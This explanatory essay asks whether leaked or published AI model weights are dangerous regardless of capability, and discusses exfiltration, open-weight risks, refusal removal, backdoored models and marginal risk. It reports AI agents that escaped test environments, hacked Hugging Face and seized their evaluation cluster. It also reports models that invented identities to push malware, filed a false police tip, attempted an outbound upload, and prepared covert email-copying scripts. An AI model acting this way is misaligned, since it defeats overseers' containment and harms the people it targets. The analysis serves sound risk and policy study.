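# Copies of a model's weights and the loss of containment

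## Weights, copies, containment, and what the question asks

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a large computer file containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model performed well. Anyone who can read the file can easily make an exact copy that works as well as the original. Some people in AI safety and security argue that once a capable model's weights leave the developer's control, the developer has lost containment for good, because nobody can be sure of finding and deleting every copy. Others answer that a copy can do harm only if someone runs it on suitable hardware and connects it to systems worth attacking, and only if the model is good enough at something harmful.

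The question is whether the danger of a copy depends on what the model can do. News coverage in 2026 made this harder to see. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Headlines described an escape, although the agents' weights stayed where they were. This section therefore begins with what can leave a developer's control.

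### Weights, copies and instances

A large model has billions of weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. To produce an answer, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and uses the weights to run a long series of calculations on those numbers. The result is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, without changing the file that stores the weights.

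Producing a model's weights costs far more than running the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He put the running cost at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The figures are from 2024, but the gap between them explains why a thief would want the weights. A thief would still need some computing power, people who understand machine learning, and possibly details of the model's architecture that the weights do not reveal. Nevo considered these needs minor compared with producing the weights.

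A copy here means a duplicate of the weights file, whether or not anyone is running it. An instance is one running process of the model, and a single copy can serve many instances at once. About 1,200 agents took part in the July episode, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, and Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* attributes about 95% of the agents to one internal OpenAI model. Because many agents can run from one copy, the number of agents doesn't show how many copies of the weights exist. Ending a process stops an instance but leaves the file, which can start another, and deleting that file doesn't remove a duplicate on someone else's disk.

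Weights by themselves only turn text into more text. To act, a model needs a harness, which is software that picks out the commands in the model's output, runs them, returns the results to the model and keeps notes between steps. A model that runs in a harness and pursues a task over many steps is an agent. The weights are a replaceable component of the agent. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reported a case in which an agent changed the model it ran on. After such a switch, the harness can keep its notes, tools and passwords while a different set of weights generates the output.

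A model's capability depends on more than its weights. The same weights can do little in a bare chat window and much more in a harness with a command line, ample memory and time to retry. A developer who tests a model before release does so in particular harnesses, and whoever later holds a copy may build a better harness.

Outsiders can also acquire some of a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they send the model very large numbers of prompts, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of using this method on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The resulting model has some of the original's skill but different weights, so it is not a copy.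 That difference may not matter to someone worried only about what the new model can do.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs them on servers it controls. Users send prompts over the internet and get answers, so the developer can watch what they ask, refuse requests and close accounts. According to CBS News, after Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

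The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Some of these models are also open-source, meaning that their source code is public. Users run the model on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, and can alter it. One alteration, which practitioners call abliteration, removes the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in remarks to CBS News. He said some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. He called the safeguards on models that customers can take home "effectively meaningless".

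Developers also publish the weights of strong models. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued against prohibiting the publication of weights, partly because defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face, for instance, turned to open-weight models when it investigated the July break-in because the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

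For whoever holds the copy, a stolen closed model is much like a published one. Nevo says in Rodriguez and Harris that monitoring no longer matters once someone runs the model independently, and that further training can remove the guardrails. But a published model is available to everyone, including defenders, while a stolen one may be held by a single intelligence service with strong reasons to keep it secret.

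### Containment and the events that go by the name of escape

Containment means the developer's ability to decide where a model runs and what it can reach, and to stop it. Losing containment is related to, but distinct from, loss of control. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported to the General Assembly in September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the panel's sense of the term as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A developer can lose containment without any loss of control in that sense. If a criminal steals a model and uses it for fraud, and the model obeys, a human is still reliably directing it, though that human is not the developer. Anyone arguing about whether "control" has been lost therefore needs to specify whose control they mean.

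Headlines blur the difference between an agent reaching outside systems and a model's weights being copied to them. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a newsletter issue headed "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic", both described agents that had hacked outside companies from internal tests. A reader could easily conclude that a model itself had moved to outside computers. Others object to the suggestion of a motive. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argued that inadequate containment is no evidence that an AI chose to escape, though he took seriously the models' skill in chaining together weaknesses in different systems. Fortune (2026) quoted a similar complaint about "going rogue", from a speaker who said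 that the agents in Anthropic's case were doing exactly what people had told them to do. The complaint about motive is fair, but it leaves open what left the developer's systems, which can be established without knowing an agent's motive.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, an essay for general readers dated 9 October, Sourbut (2026) sets motive aside and separates four kinds of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The names are his, but the account below explains them in the terms already introduced.

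Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, wherever the intruder's weights are. Sourbut groups it with ordinary cybercrime, which he estimates does trillions of dollars of damage a year but is largely manageable.

An agent breaks out when it reaches systems beyond the environment its developer permitted, while its weights stay where they are. The July agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

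In a full escape, the model itself runs on machines outside the developer's control, and the developer can no longer switch it off. This normally requires exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of weights out of the developer's systems, by people or, in principle, by the model itself (self-exfiltration). ITWeb discusses a more demanding standard, the "self-sovereign" agent that researchers in Singapore and Berkeley described in March 2026. Such an agent earns revenue, keeps the money in a wallet whose keys it holds, buys its own computing power and replicates to persist. The July agents did none of these things. An escaped model could run on hijacked machines without earning anything, so it would not need to do all of them.

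Insider infiltration is the only case in which no barrier has to fail. An AI system that already holds a trusted position in an organisation uses its legitimate passwords and duties against that organisation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) observes that organisations are giving AI tools tasks that people used to do, while the field of personnel security, which has decades of experience with untrustworthy staff, has had almost no contact with the people building the tools.

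When Sourbut wrote, breaking in and breaking out had happened, but he regarded full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". News from the following two months gives no clear reason to revise that assessment. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware, and that the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false tip with the Philadelphia police. Neither episode involved moving weights. The same month, the Canadian company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model under test had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The file was a test string and the attempt failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026).

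An event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November comes closer to infiltration. According to Hindustan Times, one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The agent had some legitimate standing and was preparing to abuse it. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour was a side effect of training the models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. The wave of American computer outages that month was a false alarm. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) traces the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, although a cabinet secretary publicly speculated about superintelligence.

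This record may be incomplete because disclosures lag. Anthropic did not report the Philadelphia tip of 18 July or the Mythos 5 episode from the summer until October, so a full escape in November might not be public knowledge in December.

Weights can also leave a company through familiar risks like burglary and espionage, without any AI doing anything unusual. Intruders at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, reached partially built AI models in one of two breaches in the autumn, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. These risks fall outside a list of what rogue AI systems do, but they may matter more to the question of copies than anything on that list.

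### Three readings of "independent of capability"

The claim that a copy is dangerous independently of capability is ambiguous, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between its meanings.

On the strong reading, a copy outside the developer's control is dangerous regardless of what the model can do, because the leak either is itself the harm or guarantees it.

The middle reading is about remedies. While the weights are on the developer's servers, the developer can ban a user, add a filter, withdraw the model or turn it off. None of these remedies works on a copy held elsewhere, whether the model is weak or capable. How much this loss matters, however, depends on what the model can do.

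The weak reading almost denies the original claim. It holds that the danger depends on the model's capability and its access, meaning the networks, credentials, money, tools and people it can reach, and not on whether the file is a copy or whose disk it is on.

Looking at models with very little capability should help separate the strong reading from the middle one. Separating the middle reading from the weak one requires comparing two situations with equal capability and equal access, where the developer can intervene in only one.

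### Four cases

Suppose first that somebody leaks a toy model, trained as a classroom exercise to complete nursery rhymes. Copies spread across the internet and nobody can delete them. The developer has completely lost containment, but nothing bad follows. This case fits the middle reading, since the developer has lost its remedies but had no harm to remedy. It doesn't fit the strong reading. Defenders of that reading might say that the leak shows poor security, and that a thief who took the toy could take a better model. That is a good reason for the developer to worry about its other models, but it doesn't make the toy dangerous.

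A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, harms nobody today if it is on a stolen disk that is unplugged. This fits the weak reading, since a file with no power supply has no access to anything. Most people would still be uneasy, and reasonably so, because whoever has the disk can plug it in next year and the developer will have no say. The file also doesn't become harmless when better models appear. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo says that he is concerned about abuse, and that if someone can do something terrible with a model, it hardly matters that its developer has a more capable one a few months later. He accepts that obsolescence matters more when countries are competing for the best technology. The middle reading explains the unease, since the harm is only potential but the developer can no longer prevent it.

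When a criminal downloads a published model and runs it, nobody has exfiltrated anything, because the developer gave up containment on purpose. Evidence that such models can help attackers has begun to appear, mostly in passing mentions. Zvi's *AI #193* lists the open-weight GLM 5.3 as able to compromise the Firefox browser, and Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Neither passage gives enough detail to be strong evidence. A better-reported case concerns ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework that the FBI warned about in November 2026. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that intruders are believed to have used it against an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An attack framework is a harness, and the episode shows what a human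 operator can do with AI without any model going rogue.

The middle and weak readings also disagree about the criminal. A second criminal might have the same skills and targets but use an equally capable closed model through an ordinary account. The developer may notice him and cut off his access, but nobody can do that to the first criminal. A defender of the weak reading can reply that an account under surveillance is a poorer kind of access, so the two criminals never had equal access. This reply works, but if "access" includes freedom from the developer's interference, the weak reading now includes the middle reading's point, and the two readings disagree only about what "access" means.

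In the remaining case, the July agents hacked an outside company while their weights stayed in place. Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, adds in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the agents took over the computing cluster running their own evaluation. The introduction to his lectures describes the episode as following almost the arc of an attempted AI takeover, without the ambition to complete one. The case supports the weak reading, because it shows that serious harm does not require exfiltration. It does not show that copies are unimportant, since the instances were running on OpenAI's own machines, which allowed the company to begin shutting the runs down after its monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July.

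### An illustrative formula

A simple formula helps to keep these considerations apart. It is an illustration only, and no published risk model lies behind it:

expected harm = q × r × a × h

Here q is the chance that a copy gets out; r is the chance that someone runs it, given that it is out; a is the chance that the model gains the access it needs, given that someone runs it; and h is the harm that its capability then allows, in lives, dollars or any other unit.

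An exercise by Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris, gives some idea of the size of q. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% confident in each of them. If their temptations are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak from insiders alone. Outsiders add to that risk. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, though Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). According to Gupta's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, protection at that level may deter criminals but still fail against a determined state.

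The value of r depends partly on hardware, and smaller models can need less of it than one might guess. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investor newsletter, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 15 television boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a mid-sized model, at only 0.39 tokens per second. The Cohere test illustrates a. The Alibaba model attempted its upload from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, that had no route to the outside, so it had no chance of reaching the server in that test.

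The table applies the factors to the four cases.

| Case | q | r | a | h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked toy model | 1 | high or low | high or low | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier model on an unplugged disk | 1 | 0 while unplugged | does not arise | high | 0 for now |
| Published model run by a criminal | 1 | 1 | depends on the targets | depends on the model | above 0 if the last two are |
| Agent that hacks a company, weights in place | 0 | does not arise | does not arise | high | 0, despite real harm |

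Because the factors multiply, expected harm is zero if any one of them is zero. The toy model has h = 0, so its expected harm is zero however widely it spreads, which is the case against the strong reading. Measuring h is hard, because nobody knows exactly what a file will do in a harness that does not exist yet, and further training can add skills after the leak. A cautious developer might therefore round a small h upwards, but the danger would still depend on capability, since the worry is about what the model may turn out to be able to do.

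As the last row of the table shows, the formula counts only harm done through a copy. Harm from an agent that breaks out from its developer's own servers needs a separate term.

A second limit concerns the middle reading. The formula has no separate term for loss of remedies, which enters through h if h is defined as the harm a model does per day multiplied by the number of days it runs. A developer can cut short a run on its own servers, but how long a copy runs elsewhere depends on the holder and on whoever can reach the holder's machines. If the model does no harm per day, h is still zero, but if it does a great deal, h becomes much larger when nobody can end the run.

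The main complication is that greater capability tends to raise the other three factors as well as h. A more capable model is more attractive to thieves and, if it can hack, might help to get its own weights out, which raises q. More people have a use for it once it is out, which raises r. It can also obtain access that nobody gave it, which raises a. IBTimes UK reports that the July agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and Mythos 5 tried to influence a human maintainer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Amodei has a stake in the matter, but his forecast involves growth in a as much as in h.

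As an invented example, suppose q is 0.1, r is 0.5, a is 0.2 and h is 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit. A successor doubles h to 200, which alone would double the expected harm to 2 units. If its capability also raises q to 0.2, r to 0.8 and a to 0.5, the expected harm rises to 16 units, and most of the increase comes from the higher probabilities.

Multiplying the factors is still valid, because r and a are probabilities given the previous step, and each set of values belongs to one particular model. It would be a mistake to reuse a weak model's first three values for a strong model and change only h.

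Two things limit how much greater capability raises some of the factors. Developers guard their best models more closely than their old ones, which keeps q down, and the largest models need more hardware than most thieves have, which keeps r down. It is unclear how closely developers guard their best models. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted by Gupta, said that protection against a state such as China would require cutting systems off from external networks, tightening supply chains and giving fewer employees access, and such steps could slow a company's model development.

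The strong reading still fails, because the toy model's product is zero whatever the values of q, r and a. But the weak reading is less reassuring, because "a file is harmless without access" is a comfort only if people control access. If a model is good enough at finding passwords, exploiting software and deceiving maintainers, access depends partly on the model.

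## Whether a copy outside the developer's control can be taken back

The middle reading assumes that a developer who loses a copy cannot get its remedies back. The argument for that assumption has four premises:

1. Weights are information, so a duplicate works as well as the original, and taking one leaves the original where it was.
2. One copy is enough to make any number of others.
3. Nobody can verify that every copy is gone.
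4. The developer's monitoring, account bans and updates work through its own servers and do not travel with the file.

If this irreversibility argument is right, the developer has permanently lost control of that model, though it may still have full control of its next one.

### Published models as a test

Open-weight models allow a test of the premises, because their developers have deliberately released the weights, which a thief could do with a closed model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Some of those will be repeat downloads, but the figure still shows that copying is easy.

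The same authors compare that release with an update to GPT-4o, a closed model. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because people who already had the file could have kept using and sharing it even if OpenAI had stopped offering it.

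The best-known leak of weights happened in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta had offered the files to researchers who applied for access, but somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a kind of download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central server has to hold it. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies, but the files kept circulating. Meta had lost control of those weights but could still decide how to release later models, and that July it published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

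A museum that recovers a stolen painting knows that the thief no longer has it, but a developer that recovers a stolen disk has no way to find out whether other copies of the weights exist. The thief may never have made one, or may have deleted the last one years ago. The premise about verification therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one people usually draw. The developer has permanently lost any assurance that it controls the model, whether or not a working copy still exists.

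Developers can try to trace copies they no longer control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes signals that a developer can embed in a model so that investigators can link altered versions to their source. These signals are harder to maintain when users hold the weights, and even a reliable signal would only identify a copy that somebody had already found.

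Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from service can still make it much less accessible, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls at the right chokepoints can work even after publication. Such measures lower the chance that a given person runs the model (r in the formula above), but not to zero. They have the most effect on casual users, who give up when a download link stops working.

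The premise about monitoring and updates holds up well for published models. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Anyone who wants the old behaviour will not install it. To detect misuse, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the abuse it sees on comparable hosted systems or altered versions that people post publicly.

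### What happens to the safeguards

A copy of the model keeps whatever training built into the weights. If the model was trained to refuse requests for malware, the copy will refuse them on a stranger's computer too, until the stranger alters the weights.

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested how long such refusals last. Its journalists used a freely available tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the report. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The Financial Times also tested other altered models with Alice, an AI safety group, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details. Google replied that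 the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. If his figures are right, each model has been downloaded about 3,700 times on average. Most users therefore don't need to spend even ten minutes altering a model, because they can download one that somebody else has altered. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated".

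The ten-minute figure is for one model and measures how quickly its refusals were removed. The test is good evidence that a copy's trained refusals offer little protection against anyone who wants to remove them. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm follows, because the figure does not measure whether the answers were correct or more useful than what a search engine would have found.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text is a more durable approach, because removing a model's refusals cannot bring out something it never learned. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered text resist malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Attempts to erase knowledge after training have worked poorly by comparison, and researchers have undone some of them by retraining a model on as few as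 ten unrelated examples.

Filtering has limits too. Casper and colleagues describe one method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also removed many harmless documents, and another that did not work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. The results so far suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone who holds a copy can also give the model the missing documents while it is running. Where filtering works, it makes the copy less capable but does not give the developer any more control over it.

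Anyone who has the file can also tamper with it and pass it on. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model encountered its trigger while running in a coding harness, it leaked the project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes this experiment in its coverage of a joint paper that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded file is the one its developer published, because testing the model's behaviour cannot establish that.

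The same paper states, "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". On this view, risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. But Microsoft and NVIDIA also write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Their paper advises companies that want to run these models responsibly to use input filters, rate limits and human oversight, but a criminal won't adopt these measures. The two statements are compatible, although the first looks like a rejection of the irreversibility argument, and together they come close to the middle reading.

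Tse and colleagues likewise distinguish irreversibility from loss of control. They call open release difficult or impossible to reverse, yet list only misuse and accidents as risks. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, has an interest in that judgement. Tse and colleagues say they will revise the framework if the evidence changes.

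### What a leak adds to what is already public

The main objection to worrying about a leak is that powerful models are already on the internet and nobody can take those back either, so a leaked model adds only the difference between what it can do and what the public ones can. Uren (2026) made this argument in a June security newsletter about Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had prompted international warnings. He wrote in the heading that advances in open-weight models "Make the Mythos Debate Moot".

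This difference is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should first establish what attackers could already do with other tools, given existing defences, and then show what the open model adds. If a library book explains a poison as well as an altered Llama 3.3 does, the model's marginal risk on that point is close to zero, however alarming its answer looks.

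Marginal risk is worth asking about but hard to measure, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the alternatives. They also warn that small increases can add up over successive releases. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before. The risk after the tenth is then 1.05^10, or about 1.63 times the starting level, but comparing each release only with the most recent models would miss this total increase. The problem is smaller for a leaked frontier model, because its marginal risk depends on how far it is ahead of the best public model on the day it leaks, and several organisations have tried to estimate that lead.

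The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, and found that it matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises in simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. An entry dated 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

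These lags give a rough answer to how long a leaked frontier model would stay unmatched. Let L be the lag and s the number of months between the model's public release and the leak. If the lag holds steady, the public models catch up L months after the release, so the leaked copy is ahead of them for

W = L − s

months, or not at all if s is larger than L. For a model that leaks before its release, s is negative and the window is longer than the lag.

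| Estimate of the lag | L | Leak 2 months before release | Leak on release day | Leak 3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, May 2026 | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 6–9 months | 4–7 months | 1–4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 8–9 months | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |

The true windows could well be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months would be nearly eight. The paper also cautions that the services hosting open models for such tests may run them in a degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is. An average also hides sudden jumps in capability. AISI saw some of its largest ever in April 2026,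 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a thief would presumably choose a model that had just made one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Uren's "moot" was therefore premature for the models he was writing about, although the gap is small enough that he may prove right later.

The calculation also assumes that the leak itself changes nothing. If a stolen model appears on a public website, it becomes the best open-weight model that day, which closes the gap for everyone at once. Other developers can also study it and build on it, so later public models may arrive sooner. If an intelligence service keeps the copy to itself, the model should instead be compared with whatever that service already had, which outsiders don't know.

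#### Why a short lead may still matter

A lead of a few months is a long time for some kinds of attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for six releases of the browser and at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. An attacker using this method needs a lead only until the update arrives, and would have many such opportunities during a four-month lead. The finding also helps the objector, since anyone can download GLM 5.3. It suggests that the public baseline is already high in this area, and that a better model could still do a lot of damage before the baseline caught up.

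The gap between open and closed models may not stay small. Epoch AI's average estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's figure fell over a similar period. The two use different methods, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing. Release policies could widen it, though. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company withholds versions it considers capable of catastrophe unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Rules that make publication safer by holding back the most dangerous open models would also make theft more consequential, because public models would take longer to match a leaked closed model.

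Years of open releases have brought no catastrophe, as people who discount the danger often point out, but this is evidence only about the models released so far, most of them much weaker than today's. LLaMA's leak did no large-scale harm, but that is little evidence about the leak of a model that can break into a browser, just as the nursery-rhyme model in the first of the four cases was little evidence about LLaMA. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. The record is also incomplete, because the holders of copies do not report to anyone, and an investigator who finds malicious code may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

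### Attackers and defenders with the same weights

The clearest documented harm from altered open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also mention text models retrained specifically for malicious tasks. These systems are far below the frontier, so copies of less capable models can also cause serious harm.

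Evidence about agents is thinner. The most relevant case is probably the attack on a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Furze, citing the Financial Times' August report, writes that up to eight agents working in parallel compromised 85 government accounts over four days. Dream, the security firm that found the evidence, regarded it as the first observed cyberattack on a government that agents had carried out autonomously from end to end. The attacker built the system from two freely downloadable agent frameworks. These are harnesses for running a model, and Furze does not identify the model used, which could have been a closed one accessed through an ordinary account. The case therefore shows that open software helps attackers, but not whether a copy of a model's weights helped in this attack.

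According to CBS News, researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions. The model then produced instructions for chemical weapons and bombs, and wrote the specification for a second assistant with fewer restrictions than itself. It did some of this without further prompting, which worried Mindgard more than the initial failure. Closed models also fail in this way, but Moonshot would have no way of knowing if a criminal did the same with Kimi on his own machine.

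Hugging Face, however, used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse and contain the July break-in, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The model's licence has no usage caps and requires no registration, so the company didn't need anyone's permission to use it during the emergency. OpenAI did not identify itself as the source of the attack until several days later. Nvidia cited the episode when it launched an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and defensive tools.

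This is a good example of a defender benefiting from weights it held itself, but people disagree about how far it generalises. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is also not a neutral source, since Hugging Face's business is distributing open models. And a closed developer could supply defenders with a model that would not refuse to examine malicious code, provided it had vetted them before the emergency began.

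### The dispute over the July letter

The companies' letter defending open weights came out on 24 July 2026. The debut of Kimi K3 had just alarmed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and there were reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter, published in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed.

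The signatories accept almost all of the irreversibility argument. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition on the grounds that closed models are no safer. Intruders can breach closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for a model's flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. The letter also includes economic arguments about cost, competition and freedom from a single supplier.

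The irreversibility of release weakens the comparison with open-source software. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a program, most users want the repair and install it. But the people most likely to exploit a model that will help with a weapon have a strong reason to keep the old file after a researcher discovers the problem. Public scrutiny can still improve the next model and warn defenders about the present one.

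Amodei answered three days later on Anthropic's website. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. But he thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones, partly because nobody can withdraw them after release. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

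He disagreed most sharply with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the size of the open-weight gap hardly matters in biology, because a public model that reached the same level would give attackers the same advantage. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where a defender with a comparable model can find a flaw and repair it. Neither example settles the question for the other field, and a release policy may need to treat the two differently.

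Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of trying to protect that business. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are cheap.

Their remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants testing before release. Because nobody can recall a published model, a harm demonstrated after release can change the rules for later models but not for the one that caused it. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close one that is already open. This favours testing first whenever a model might be dangerous, although defenders go without the model in the meantime.

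Staged release, as with GLM-5.3, can keep the choice open for longer, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment. Either approach works only for developers who take part. Amodei acknowledges this limit in his own proposal, saying that effective testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement.

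## What a copied file needs before it can do anything

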